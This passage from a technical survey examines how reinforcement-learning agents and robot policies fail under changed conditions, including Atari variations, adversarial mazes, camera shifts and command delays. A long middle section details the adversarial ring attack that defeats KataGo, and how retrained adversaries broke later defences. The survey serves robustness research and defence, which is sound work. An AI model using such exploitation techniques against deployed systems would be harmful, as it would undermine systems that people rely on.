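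Both agents still failed when changes affected how the game worked. Neither scored anything in Freeway once the cars stopped or in Kangaroo once the enemies were gone. When the boxers swapped positions, both did far worse than the agent that used ordinary pixels. A mask shows two boxers but not which one the agent controls, so the agents may have learned to tell the boxers apart by their starting positions.

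SCoBots, which receive object properties and choose actions with a decision tree, lost less performance overall than any other agent. Their performance fell by less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 variations that people had played. A decision tree is a series of explicit tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, so it has no convolutional filters that an unfamiliar image could disturb.

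Even a perfect list of objects does not tell an agent which of them matter. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which symbolic agents that played Pong from object positions also learned to follow the opponent's paddle. If the policy is a decision tree, however, a designer can see which objects it uses, remove the opponent from its inputs and retrain it.

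## Particular patterns that defeat otherwise strong agents

Researchers can test a suspected weakness by choosing what to change in a game, as when they froze the opponent's paddle in Pong or stopped the cars in Freeway. But agents also fail in situations that nobody has thought to test, some so rare that they hardly affect the agent's average score. To find these, researchers have used programs to search for the situations in which an agent does worst.

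### What a high average can hide

Suppose a navigation agent always fails on one maze layout in a thousand and always succeeds on the rest. Its average success rate is 99.9 per cent, the same as that of an agent that fails at random in one episode out of a thousand, whatever the layout. The agent that fails at random will probably succeed if it tries again, but the other will fail on its bad layout every time, so anyone who can choose the layout can make it fail.

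Random testing can easily miss such a layout. If an agent fails on one maze in a thousand, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests in a row and a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000. For a failure rate of p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. An experimenter therefore needs about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. At one minute per test, 3 million tests would take nearly six years.

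Training to maximize the average success rate does little to make the agent learn the rare layout, which appears only once in every thousand episodes. Mastering it raises the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a one-point improvement on all the other layouts raises it by about ten times as much. The agent also gets very little practice on the rare layout.

### Mazes chosen to defeat the agent

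In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate procedurally generated 3D mazes from a first-person view, a task on which agents had recently matched average human performance. They optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, and found some surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents could not find the goal.

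A basic search for mazes that defeat an agent starts with a batch of random mazes and runs the agent several times in each. It keeps the maze with the lowest success rate, moves a few walls to make new versions, tests those, and repeats. The experimenter can do this without knowing anything about the agent's network.

The search can also select mazes in which the agent was merely unlucky. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in every maze, and the experimenter runs it five times in each of 10,000 mazes. It will fail all five times in about three mazes by chance. The experimenter therefore has to run the agent again in the selected mazes and count only the new results.

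The failures are more informative because the mazes are simple. A strong agent's failure in a simple maze suggests that it has learned something narrower than how to find its way around. For example, if the training mazes nearly always had long corridors, the agent might never have learned to search an open room. A search for low scores could instead produce long, winding mazes that would defeat anyone, and failures in those would reveal little about the agent's assumptions.

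Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, including agents with significantly different architectures. The failures are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run and more likely to come from something the agents had in common, such as the distribution of mazes they trained on. Transfer also lets an experimenter search for mazes that cause failures using an agent that takes little compute to run, then try those mazes on an agent that takes more.

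One could test the explanation by adding the mazes the agent fails to its training and then searching for new failures. The second search is essential because the agent might learn only the added mazes. Researchers have done the same in Go, searching for more weaknesses after each repair.

### Searching through images

Researchers can also search for revealing images instead of layouts. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained a network to turn a list of 100 numbers into a game screen. They then adjusted the numbers to find screens that produced a chosen response in the agent, such as a high estimated value for a particular action.

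In Seaquest, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. A search for screens on which the agent gave a high value to an action turned up many with very little oxygen. This happened for every action, although going up was the only sensible choice. When the agent then played the real game, it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

Running the real game was necessary because a generated screen may show a situation that never occurs in play. The flaw was common enough to find without a search. The researchers acknowledged that the 10,000 frames they had used to train the image network already contained evidence of it, but reviewing a handful of generated screens was much easier.

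### Groups and liberties in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing a large group usually loses the game.

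*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The main outputs of KataGo's network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses this network to search ahead. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows a promising sequence of moves to a new position and evaluates it with the network. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training the network to match the moves that the search preferred and to predict who would win.

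Both players in Go see the whole board, so hidden information cannot explain KataGo's mistakes. In self-play, KataGo met only the kinds of position that it tended to create. Go still seems a good setting for producing a policy without weaknesses, because each side in self-play gains by exploiting the other's errors, and an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

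### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could affect a game only by placing stones or passing, like any other player. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

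The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against the strongest version of KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent of the computation that KataGo's had. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally treat the stray stones as captured, but under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, it received no points for the territory around them.

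Wang and colleagues easily removed this weakness by adding a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack against the protected version, they obtained a second adversary that won by a completely different method.

The new adversary drew KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of each game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues had trained this adversary against the protected version, but it worked just as well against the ordinary version, which lacks the extra rule. The table gives its results against the ordinary version.

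| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. More search helped it against the adversary but was not a practical defence, since 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The results at the highest settings are less precise. With 50 games each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adversary's win rate are about 69 to 91 per cent at 1 million visits and 58 to 84 per cent at 10 million, so the difference may be due to chance.

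Search probably helps so little because it depends on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture is still many moves away, nearly every position in the search contains the same ring, and the network misjudges it each time. Only a search deep enough to reach the capture corrects the mistake.

The adversary beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but lost to amateurs. Wang and colleagues took those losses as evidence that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not become better at Go. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not help it, so it did not win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

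### People can learn the pattern

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. Playing on a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used similar attacks against several strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

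The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's replies, but the other programs replied differently. A person who understood the strategy could adapt to each opponent, so the adversary's low win rates understate how widely the weakness is shared.

Wang and colleagues describe similar work by another group, which trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program that popularised this kind of self-play. The adversary won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits, but Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits may not have been stronger than the best human players.

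### Why a ring might mislead the network

The cause is not known for certain. One proposed explanation is based on the small filters of a convolutional network, because of which it needs many layers to connect one end of a large group to the other. The network could learn to judge whether a group is in danger by passing a count of liberties along the stones.

Suppose the network stores a count at every stone, beginning with the liberties next to that stone. At each layer, it passes the counts one stone further in both directions and adds what arrives. In a straight line, the counts stop at the ends, so every stone eventually has the correct total. A ring of twelve stones has no ends, so after twelve layers each count has travelled all the way round in both directions. If the ring has five liberties, each stone now has a total of at least ten, and the network would judge the ring to be twice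 as safe as it is.

KataGo's network also combines information from the entire board in a single step called global pooling. But an average or maximum over the board does not show which stones are connected to each other, so global pooling would not necessarily correct the count.

The idea that KataGo counts liberties twice fits its confidence that it will win until just before the capture, but there is little direct evidence for it. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap. A few of the values in layer 26 differed clearly, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same values in a similar way. The response to the ring therefore occurs in a specific part of the network, but these measurements do not show that the network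 is counting liberties twice.

Later work also suggests that convolutional filters alone are not to blame. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose layers can compare distant parts of the board directly. The transformer remained vulnerable to ring attacks. It could have learned a similar way of passing counts. It was also trained through self-play, where large rings may be too rare for any network to learn to judge them. Both explanations could be true, because a faulty counting method could survive training if it rarely led to a lost game.

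### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This gradually stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even though that version used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired versions. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 version with 4,096 visits, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games against the same version with 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but set up the position slightly differently. KataGo had learned to handle the attacks it had practised and many similar ones, but not every attack of this kind.

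The repair did make KataGo harder to exploit. The adversary's additional training took more than half as much computation as its original training and produced a much lower win rate. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more training on such positions could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation, but they had not measured how that amount would grow.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more systematically. The first was training on positions that people had constructed, as KataGo's developers had done. The second was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated between training a new adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was the transformer. Some of these defences protected KataGo against earlier attacks, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that defeated all three.

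The new attack that matters most for the conjecture about rings is the "gift" attack, which did not use a ring. Even a complete explanation of the ring would therefore leave other weaknesses to find. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same work, also describes some of the adversaries that defeated the researchers' defences as qualitatively new.

The attacker has an advantage in all of these tests because it searches for a weakness after the defender has finished training. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, and suggests that a working defence might use this. For example, a program that kept learning could adapt to a new attack after losing a few games. A few early failures may be acceptable on a Go server, but not when a program is driving a car.

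### Clustered and scattered failures

Go has too many positions for anyone to map where a program fails. Simple control tasks make such a map possible. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied the starting conditions of three tasks and recorded which ones led to failure:

- In Cart Pole, the familiar pole-balancing task, the tests varied the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning.
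- In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. The tests varied the horizontal and vertical force on it at the start.
- In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a car back and forth to climb out of a valley. The tests varied the car's position and speed.

Agents were trained with three algorithms on each task, eight in total across the tasks, and each agent was tested up to 100,000 times. In every task, many failures formed solid clusters, and agents trained with different algorithms tended to fail in the same regions. These were mostly regions a person would expect to be hard, such as those where a cart is moving fast near the edge of its permitted range. Other failures were scattered among successful tests, in places nobody would have predicted from the task.

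Lin and colleagues confirmed that a suitable sequence of actions could solve even the hardest starting conditions, so the failures were due to the agents rather than impossible tests. However, the maps cover only nine agents, and these received exact positions and speeds instead of images, so the maps do not show whether failures of visual perception would have the same shape.

The shape of the failure region determines how best to look for failures. Suppose two starting conditions each vary from 0 to 1, and the agent fails inside a square with sides of 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of all cases. An evenly spaced 20-by-20 grid of tests is certain to hit the square, while 400 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If the same 0.25 per cent consisted of thousands of tiny scattered spots, the grid would have no such advantage.

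After finding one failure in a cluster, the tester can also test nearby conditions to find where the cluster ends, then retrain the agent on those conditions or avoid using it in them. A scattered failure may have only successes around it, so finding it doesn't help the tester locate others, and correcting it may not fix them. The tester can still estimate how common such failures are by testing at random.

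### Testing the hardest cases first

Lin and colleagues designed a testing method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), around these two patterns. It places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones, which suits clusters and still covers the rest of the space. The tester also names a region that looks difficult, and PRT tests it first. In Cart Pole, this region was the outer edge of the permitted starting conditions.

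One experiment compared PRT with other methods on agents that rarely failed, and added the Humanoid environment, in which a simulated person has to walk without falling. In 100,000 random tests, these agents failed between 56 and 226 times. The table gives the number of tests before each method found its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz and QD use rewards to guide the search.

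| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

PRT found failures much sooner than random testing in all four tasks, but its advantage depended on how well the tester had guessed where the failures would be. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected a stationary car at the bottom of the valley to be the hardest case. The failures were somewhat further to the right, and PRT needed far more tests to find them than it did in Cart Pole or Lunar Lander.

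In Cart Pole, every successful test earned a reward of exactly 500, so the reward-guided methods could not distinguish successes that had come close to failure from the rest. They did worse than random testing. In Mountain Car, tests near the failures earned low rewards, which guided MDPFuzz to the failures.

However, that result overstates MDPFuzz's efficiency, because the 96 tests exclude 2,000 successful tests that it needed beforehand. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would have had about a two in three chance of finding a failure.

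Methods that concentrate on known failures can miss others. In Cart Pole, QD found many failures but overlooked a group in which the cart started at the far left with almost no speed, and further tests were unlikely to reveal it. This gap would not have been apparent from the number of failures alone.

Testing at evenly spaced settings becomes impossible when many conditions vary at once. Humanoid has 47 starting values, and testing just two settings of each in every combination would take about 140 trillion tests, so Lin and colleagues did not try to map its failures. An image of 7,056 pixels has far more dimensions, so a tester has to vary a few meaningful properties, such as object positions, instead of the pixels.

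### What each kind of search can find

Random sampling is the only one of these approaches that estimates how often an agent fails. The estimate applies to the conditions the tester samples from, and it becomes unreliable if users or opponents behave differently. KataGo's near-perfect record against ordinary players was accurate, but it did not predict how KataGo would perform once people learned about rings.

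A search over layouts can reach cases that random sampling would take years to produce, but it can only vary the properties the experimenter lets it change. A search that moves walls will not reveal that an agent fails when the walls change colour. It will also miss failures that depend on timing, such as a missile that always falls between two observations, unless it can change the timing. Random sampling is still needed to find out how common the bad layouts it finds are.

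An adversary is better suited to finding failures that take a long series of moves to set up. KataGo would almost never build the necessary ring against an opponent that placed stones at random. But training such an adversary takes a lot of computation. The ring attack took about 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, while PRT found its first failure in Cart Pole in about two seconds.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an alternative that takes less compute and searches for difficult settings without training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each of many kinds of case instead of a single overall winner, so it can record other weaknesses alongside the most severe one. The method works with any kind of agent, but a search over settings may miss a strategy that depends on responding to the agent over hundreds of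 moves.

Realism also matters when searching for attacks. Wang and colleagues discuss an attack that made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. The altered history made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which it might never do. An adversary who could force moves on an opponent would also have easier ways to win. The ring attack is stronger evidence of a practical weakness because the adversary reached every position through legal play.

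None of these methods can prove that an agent has no weaknesses. A successful adversary shows that an opponent can beat the agent at least that badly, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search covered the wrong strategies or stopped too soon. Researchers can calculate the best possible opponent exactly in some small games, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for such a calculation.

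## Robots and general-purpose agents when the camera, body or interface changes

A robot can break assumptions that a simulator satisfies automatically. KataGo can search for an hour before it moves because the board stays the same in the meantime, and the Atari emulator pauses until the agent chooses an action. Physical equipment keeps running while the agent chooses, and no two cameras or joysticks are exactly alike.

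### A world that does not wait

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, use the term "real-time reinforcement learning" for settings where the environment keeps changing while the agent decides, so the situation that prompted an action has passed by the time the action takes effect.

Suppose a paddle is 8 pixels from its target, and at each decision the agent commands it to move half the remaining distance. If the commands take effect two decisions late, the agent keeps commanding large movements because it can't yet see the results of the earlier ones. The table gives the distance to the target at each decision, with negative numbers for overshooting.

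| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Orders two decisions late | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Same delay, but the agent allows for orders already sent | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent subtracts the movements it has already ordered before it chooses the next one. The same idea works for any fixed delay. If an action takes effect d decisions late, the agent can treat the current state and its last d actions together as one larger state:

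(sₜ, aₜ₋d, …, aₜ₋₁)

If the state includes both the latest observed screen and the actions still pending, the next state depends only on the current one and the new action, so the problem is again a Markov decision process. The larger state requires more learning, because with Atari's 18 actions and a delay of two decisions, each screen can occur with 324 different pairs of pending actions. It also contains no information about random events during the delay, so even the best policy may score less than it would without the delay.

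Because acting more often doesn't shorten a mechanical delay, it increases the number of pending actions. Very short time steps also make the values of different actions harder to tell apart.

### Atari with a camera and a joystick

Javed and colleagues built a system that lets an agent play Atari games in the physical world. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, runs the emulator and shows the game on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer runs the agent, and a robot with three motors moves an unmodified joystick and presses its button. Markers at the corners of the screen help the software locate the game in the camera's image, and two more at the side encode the reward. The system costs less than $1,000.

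Much of the work went into keeping the equipment intact. Plastic gears wore out, so the builders replaced them with metal ones. The robot's jerky movements then wore out the joystick, a model that people use for years, so the builders made the movements smoother. They also added a reflex that briefly releases a motor when it draws too much current.

The delay was measured by displaying a marker that stood for a particular action and timing how long it took for the joystick's wires to register that action. The average was roughly 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, which is similar to a person's reaction time. This includes delays from the screen, camera, image processing and motors, but not the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

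The agent chose an action every second camera frame, or 15 times a second, so about two and a half decisions passed before an action took effect. Its network received running averages of recent images and recent actions. The action average summarized the pending actions but didn't list each one. The action encoding had separate parts for vertical movement, horizontal movement and the fire button, and the network combined it with the image after the first convolutional stage. Javed and colleagues didn't compare this agent with one that lacked the action history, so how much the history helped is unclear.

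The agent learned to play Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each game had at least four runs of five and a half hours, and the results were consistent between runs. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. Each run covered about 1.2 million frames, less than one per cent of the 200 million that researchers often use in the emulator.

A delay of 165 milliseconds therefore doesn't prevent learning in these games. The experiment doesn't show how much the delay reduces performance, because it didn't include a comparison with the same agent playing in an emulator.

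### A second copy of the robot

Javed and colleagues next trained agents for six hours on each game and tested the policies without further learning. They ran each policy on the robot and joystick it had trained with, then on a second robot and joystick of the same design. All six policies did worse on the second set.

The loss was largest in games that demand precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but consistently missed the ball narrowly. A small delay can cause such a miss. Suppose the paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves 4 pixels per frame. If the second joystick returns to its centre two frames later than the first, the paddle travels 8 pixels too far, half its height.

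On two of the games, the agent continued learning on the second robot, and its performance improved. The agent's design could evidently cope with the new equipment, so at least part of the drop in performance came from an assumption it had learned about how the old equipment responded. However, the robot and the joystick changed together, and the timing explanation is based mainly on watching the games. Adding a known delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds to the original robot would test that explanation directly.

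### Policies built on vision-language models

Unlike the Physical Atari agent, which learned from scratch, a **vision-language-action model** starts from a large network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. It receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and usually the robot's joint positions, and it produces movement commands. One might expect such broad training to make the model less sensitive to how a particular scene looks.

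Most of these models learn their movements by imitating recordings of people operating a robot, so a failure is not evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Such failures are still relevant to perception, because the trained policy has to turn images into actions.

Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Several models succeed on more than 95 per cent of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the conditions of these tasks and tested ten models without further training. The table gives success rates for six of these models, in per cent.

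| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

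The average success rate across all ten models fell from 91 per cent to 28 per cent when the camera moved, and to 31 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. New lighting reduced the average to 61 per cent, but OpenVLA almost always failed under it.

The second and third rows show how much a camera on the robot's wrist can help. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that films the whole scene, so a model with a wrist camera still received one familiar view. When they replaced the scene camera's image with a black one, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded on 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. When both images were black, success fell almost to zero. A wrist camera is similar to the agent-centred view that helped in some grid games.

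The tests also showed that several models relied on where objects usually were and had not learned to look for the target elsewhere. These models coped well with extra objects on the table, but did much worse when the target itself was somewhere new.

### One comparison with reinforcement learning

RIPT-VLA is a version of OpenVLA-OFT with additional training by reinforcement learning, which allows a rare direct comparison. The two models scored almost the same. RIPT-VLA was about one point lower with a moved camera, half a point lower with a new starting pose and two points higher with different lighting.

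The extra training evidently didn't remove the dependence on the camera. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded on 97 per cent of the original tasks, so the reward gave almost no signal for reducing that dependence unless training included unfamiliar cameras. A comparison of one pair of models can't show what reinforcement learning would do with varied cameras.

### Newer models

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six more recent models on the LIBERO-Plus tests. Two of the six are world-action models, which use learned predictions of video or of how the scene will change. On the original tasks, each model succeeded on 96.5 to 98.1 per cent of attempts. The average success rate fell to 58 per cent with changes to the camera, 60 per cent with changes to the robot and 95 per cent with changes to the lighting.

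The newer models therefore handled lighting well but succeeded much less often when the geometry changed. Their weaknesses also differed. With a moved camera, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 64 per cent of the time and FastWAM, one of the world-action models, 45 per cent. With the robot change, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 38 per cent of the time and FastWAM 72 per cent. These differences were not visible in the models' near-perfect scores on the original tasks.

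In LIBERO-Plus, the robot category changes the arm's starting pose, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a change in the robot's appearance or body. These results therefore don't measure transfer to another robot. Only three of the six models met the benchmark's strictest standard for reproducing the official set-up. Those three averaged 60, 62 and 95 per cent in the three categories, so the pattern doesn't depend on the other three models. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times but didn't retrain the models, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

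### Why geometry matters more than light

A simple camera model shows why a small movement can do so much harm. If an object is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it, it appears at a horizontal distance from the centre of the image of

u = fX / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Take an image 224 pixels wide and a focal length of 250 pixels. If the camera turns by 5 degrees, an object that was at the centre moves by about 22 pixels. A policy that still relied on the old viewpoint would place the object almost 9 centimetres to one side, at a distance of one metre.

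The network may still recognise the object in its new position in the image, but it maps that position to the wrong place in the room. The gripper also shifts in the image, so a policy that steered only by the gap between gripper and object might be less affected. But most of these models also receive the arm's joint positions, which haven't changed, so the learned relation between joint positions and the image no longer holds.

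A uniform change in lighting leaves every edge where it was. If each pixel x becomes αx + β, with α above zero, an agent can remove the change by subtracting the image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

(αx + β − (αμ + β)) / (ασ) = (x − μ) / σ

The Physical Atari agent normalises its images in this way. Real lighting also creates shadows and reflections, which this calculation doesn't remove. However, a model can learn from many photographs that objects look different in different light, though it can't learn from photographs alone how far a particular robot should reach.

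The formula also explains why moving a camera sideways is harder to correct than turning it. A shift of 3 centimetres moves an object one metre away by 7.5 pixels in the image and an object 10 centimetres away by 75, so no single adjustment of the flat image can undo both. Wrist cameras are often about 10 centimetres from the object, which is consistent with the finding in *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) that moving a wrist camera by 3 centimetres could halve the success rate.

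### Covered images, false positions and late commands

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance, not all of them visual, at three strengths. On average, the models kept 33 per cent of their undisturbed success rate when something covered part of the image, 39 per cent when the reported position of the gripper contained errors, and 48 per cent when commands arrived late.

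The table gives success rates for π0.5, a successor of π0 that succeeded on 97 per cent of attempts without disturbance.

| Disturbance, from mild to strong | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity changed by 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Camera turned by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees and moved by up to 1, 3 or 5 cm | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the image covered | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
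| Typical errors of 1, 3 or 5 cm in the gripper's reported position, with errors in its angle | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Commands delayed by 1, 3 or 5 steps | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
| One, three or five extra objects | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

The comparison with undisturbed attempts is suspect because something besides the named disturbances probably lowered the scores, and Chen and colleagues don't identify it. Very light image compression, which should be barely visible, reduced the success of π0.5 from 97 to 74.5 per cent, and adding five objects did less harm than adding one. Other models also lost about a quarter of their success under the mildest disturbances.

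Comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same change avoids most of this problem. Stronger lighting changes made no difference to π0.5, while a stronger camera change, covering or delay each lowered its score by about 40 points. Not all of these drops come from a bad assumption, because with 40 per cent of the image covered, the target may be invisible, and no policy could find it from that image alone.

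Delaying commands did more damage than dropping them. When the experimenters dropped between 5 and 20 per cent of commands at random, the seven models kept 70 per cent of their success on average, and all did better than with delays. The paddle example suggests why. A dropped command leaves the paddle where it was, so the next observation still shows the correct distance. When commands arrive late, the agent reacts again to an error it has already told the paddle to correct.

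π0.5 also carried out ten commands before it received new images, so it couldn't correct a mistake immediately. Real equipment would add the time the model takes to compute. Wang and colleagues measured between 19 and 59 milliseconds per call for their six models, though not under matched conditions, and the simulated world stands still during that time.

### Training on several views

If a policy depends on the camera because the camera never moved in training, adding other views should help. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with π0.5 in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout so the model couldn't rely on an unchanged view.

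They returned the simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment from the usual camera and from a changed one. This produced about 339,000 pairs of images, each pair sharing the same correct action. They trained one version on these pairs in the ordinary way and a second with an added penalty whenever its predictions for the two views differed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

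| Training | Usual camera | Changed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Pairs of views | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Pairs of views and penalty for disagreement | 94.2 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional views, which is strong evidence that the original failure came from a learned assumption. The penalty added another seven points, and the result held across three training runs.

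Both predictions already have the same target, but the penalty also pushes the model specifically towards giving the same answer from both cameras. If the correct value is 10, for example, predictions of 8 and 12 have the same ordinary error as two predictions of 8, but the penalty raises the loss only for the first pair. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to images from different moments, where the actions should differ, success with changed cameras fell to 26 per cent.

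The training and test cameras in the table came from the same range of positions. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues left parts of that range out of training. The penalty still helped with new distances, horizontal angles and camera rotations, but it lowered success at a new camera height and with the usual camera.

They also trained a real robot with three synchronised cameras. From familiar camera positions, the robot succeeded on 79 of 90 attempts with the penalty and 80 without it. From three new positions, the penalty raised the number of successes from 48 to 67. The hardest task was to take headphones off a stand, where successes rose from 5 to 14 out of 30 attempts. Many of the remaining failures occurred near the moment of contact, when the thin headband was unclear in the camera image, a problem that agreement between views can't fix.

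### Restoring the familiar view

Heo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used a separate network to redraw the current camera images as the training cameras would have shown the scene. With large shifts of the scene camera, of up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees, π0.5 alone succeeded on 45 per cent of attempts. Additional training on many views raised this to 86 per cent, and redrawing the images raised it to 92.5 per cent.

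They compared several ways of redrawing the view on LIBERO's longest tasks. Without correction, π0.5 averaged 49 per cent success from new viewpoints. Treating the scene as flat and stretching the image reduced this to 32 per cent, probably because objects at different distances need different corrections. Using the simulator's exact depth for every pixel gave 81 per cent. The learned method gave 89 per cent, close to the 92 per cent from the original viewpoint.

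This method requires the positions of the old and new cameras, and it can fail when the new view hides part of the scene. The network also had to train on simulated images before it worked in LIBERO, although the original version worked with a scene camera in the real-robot tests. Redrawing two images to correct the viewpoint added a delay of about 37 milliseconds.

Heo and colleagues argue that additional training on many views makes a model forget. In their experiments, success from the original camera declined as this training continued, and training on one task didn't help with new views of the other nine. Huang and colleagues found no decline in success from the usual camera when their training covered the full range of views and all 40 tasks, so this kind of training doesn't always cause forgetting.

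### Shortcuts in robot data

A policy can also use the viewpoint as a cue for which task to perform. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on a real robot with one instruction from viewpoint A and a different one from viewpoint B, so the viewpoint alone was enough to identify the task. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

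Large robot datasets can create the same link by accident. Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million recorded episodes, but it combines smaller datasets from different laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of those datasets. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in a different dataset.

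Xing and colleagues measured the strength of such links using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. For two datasets of equal size with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the normalised value is

4 / (C + 4)

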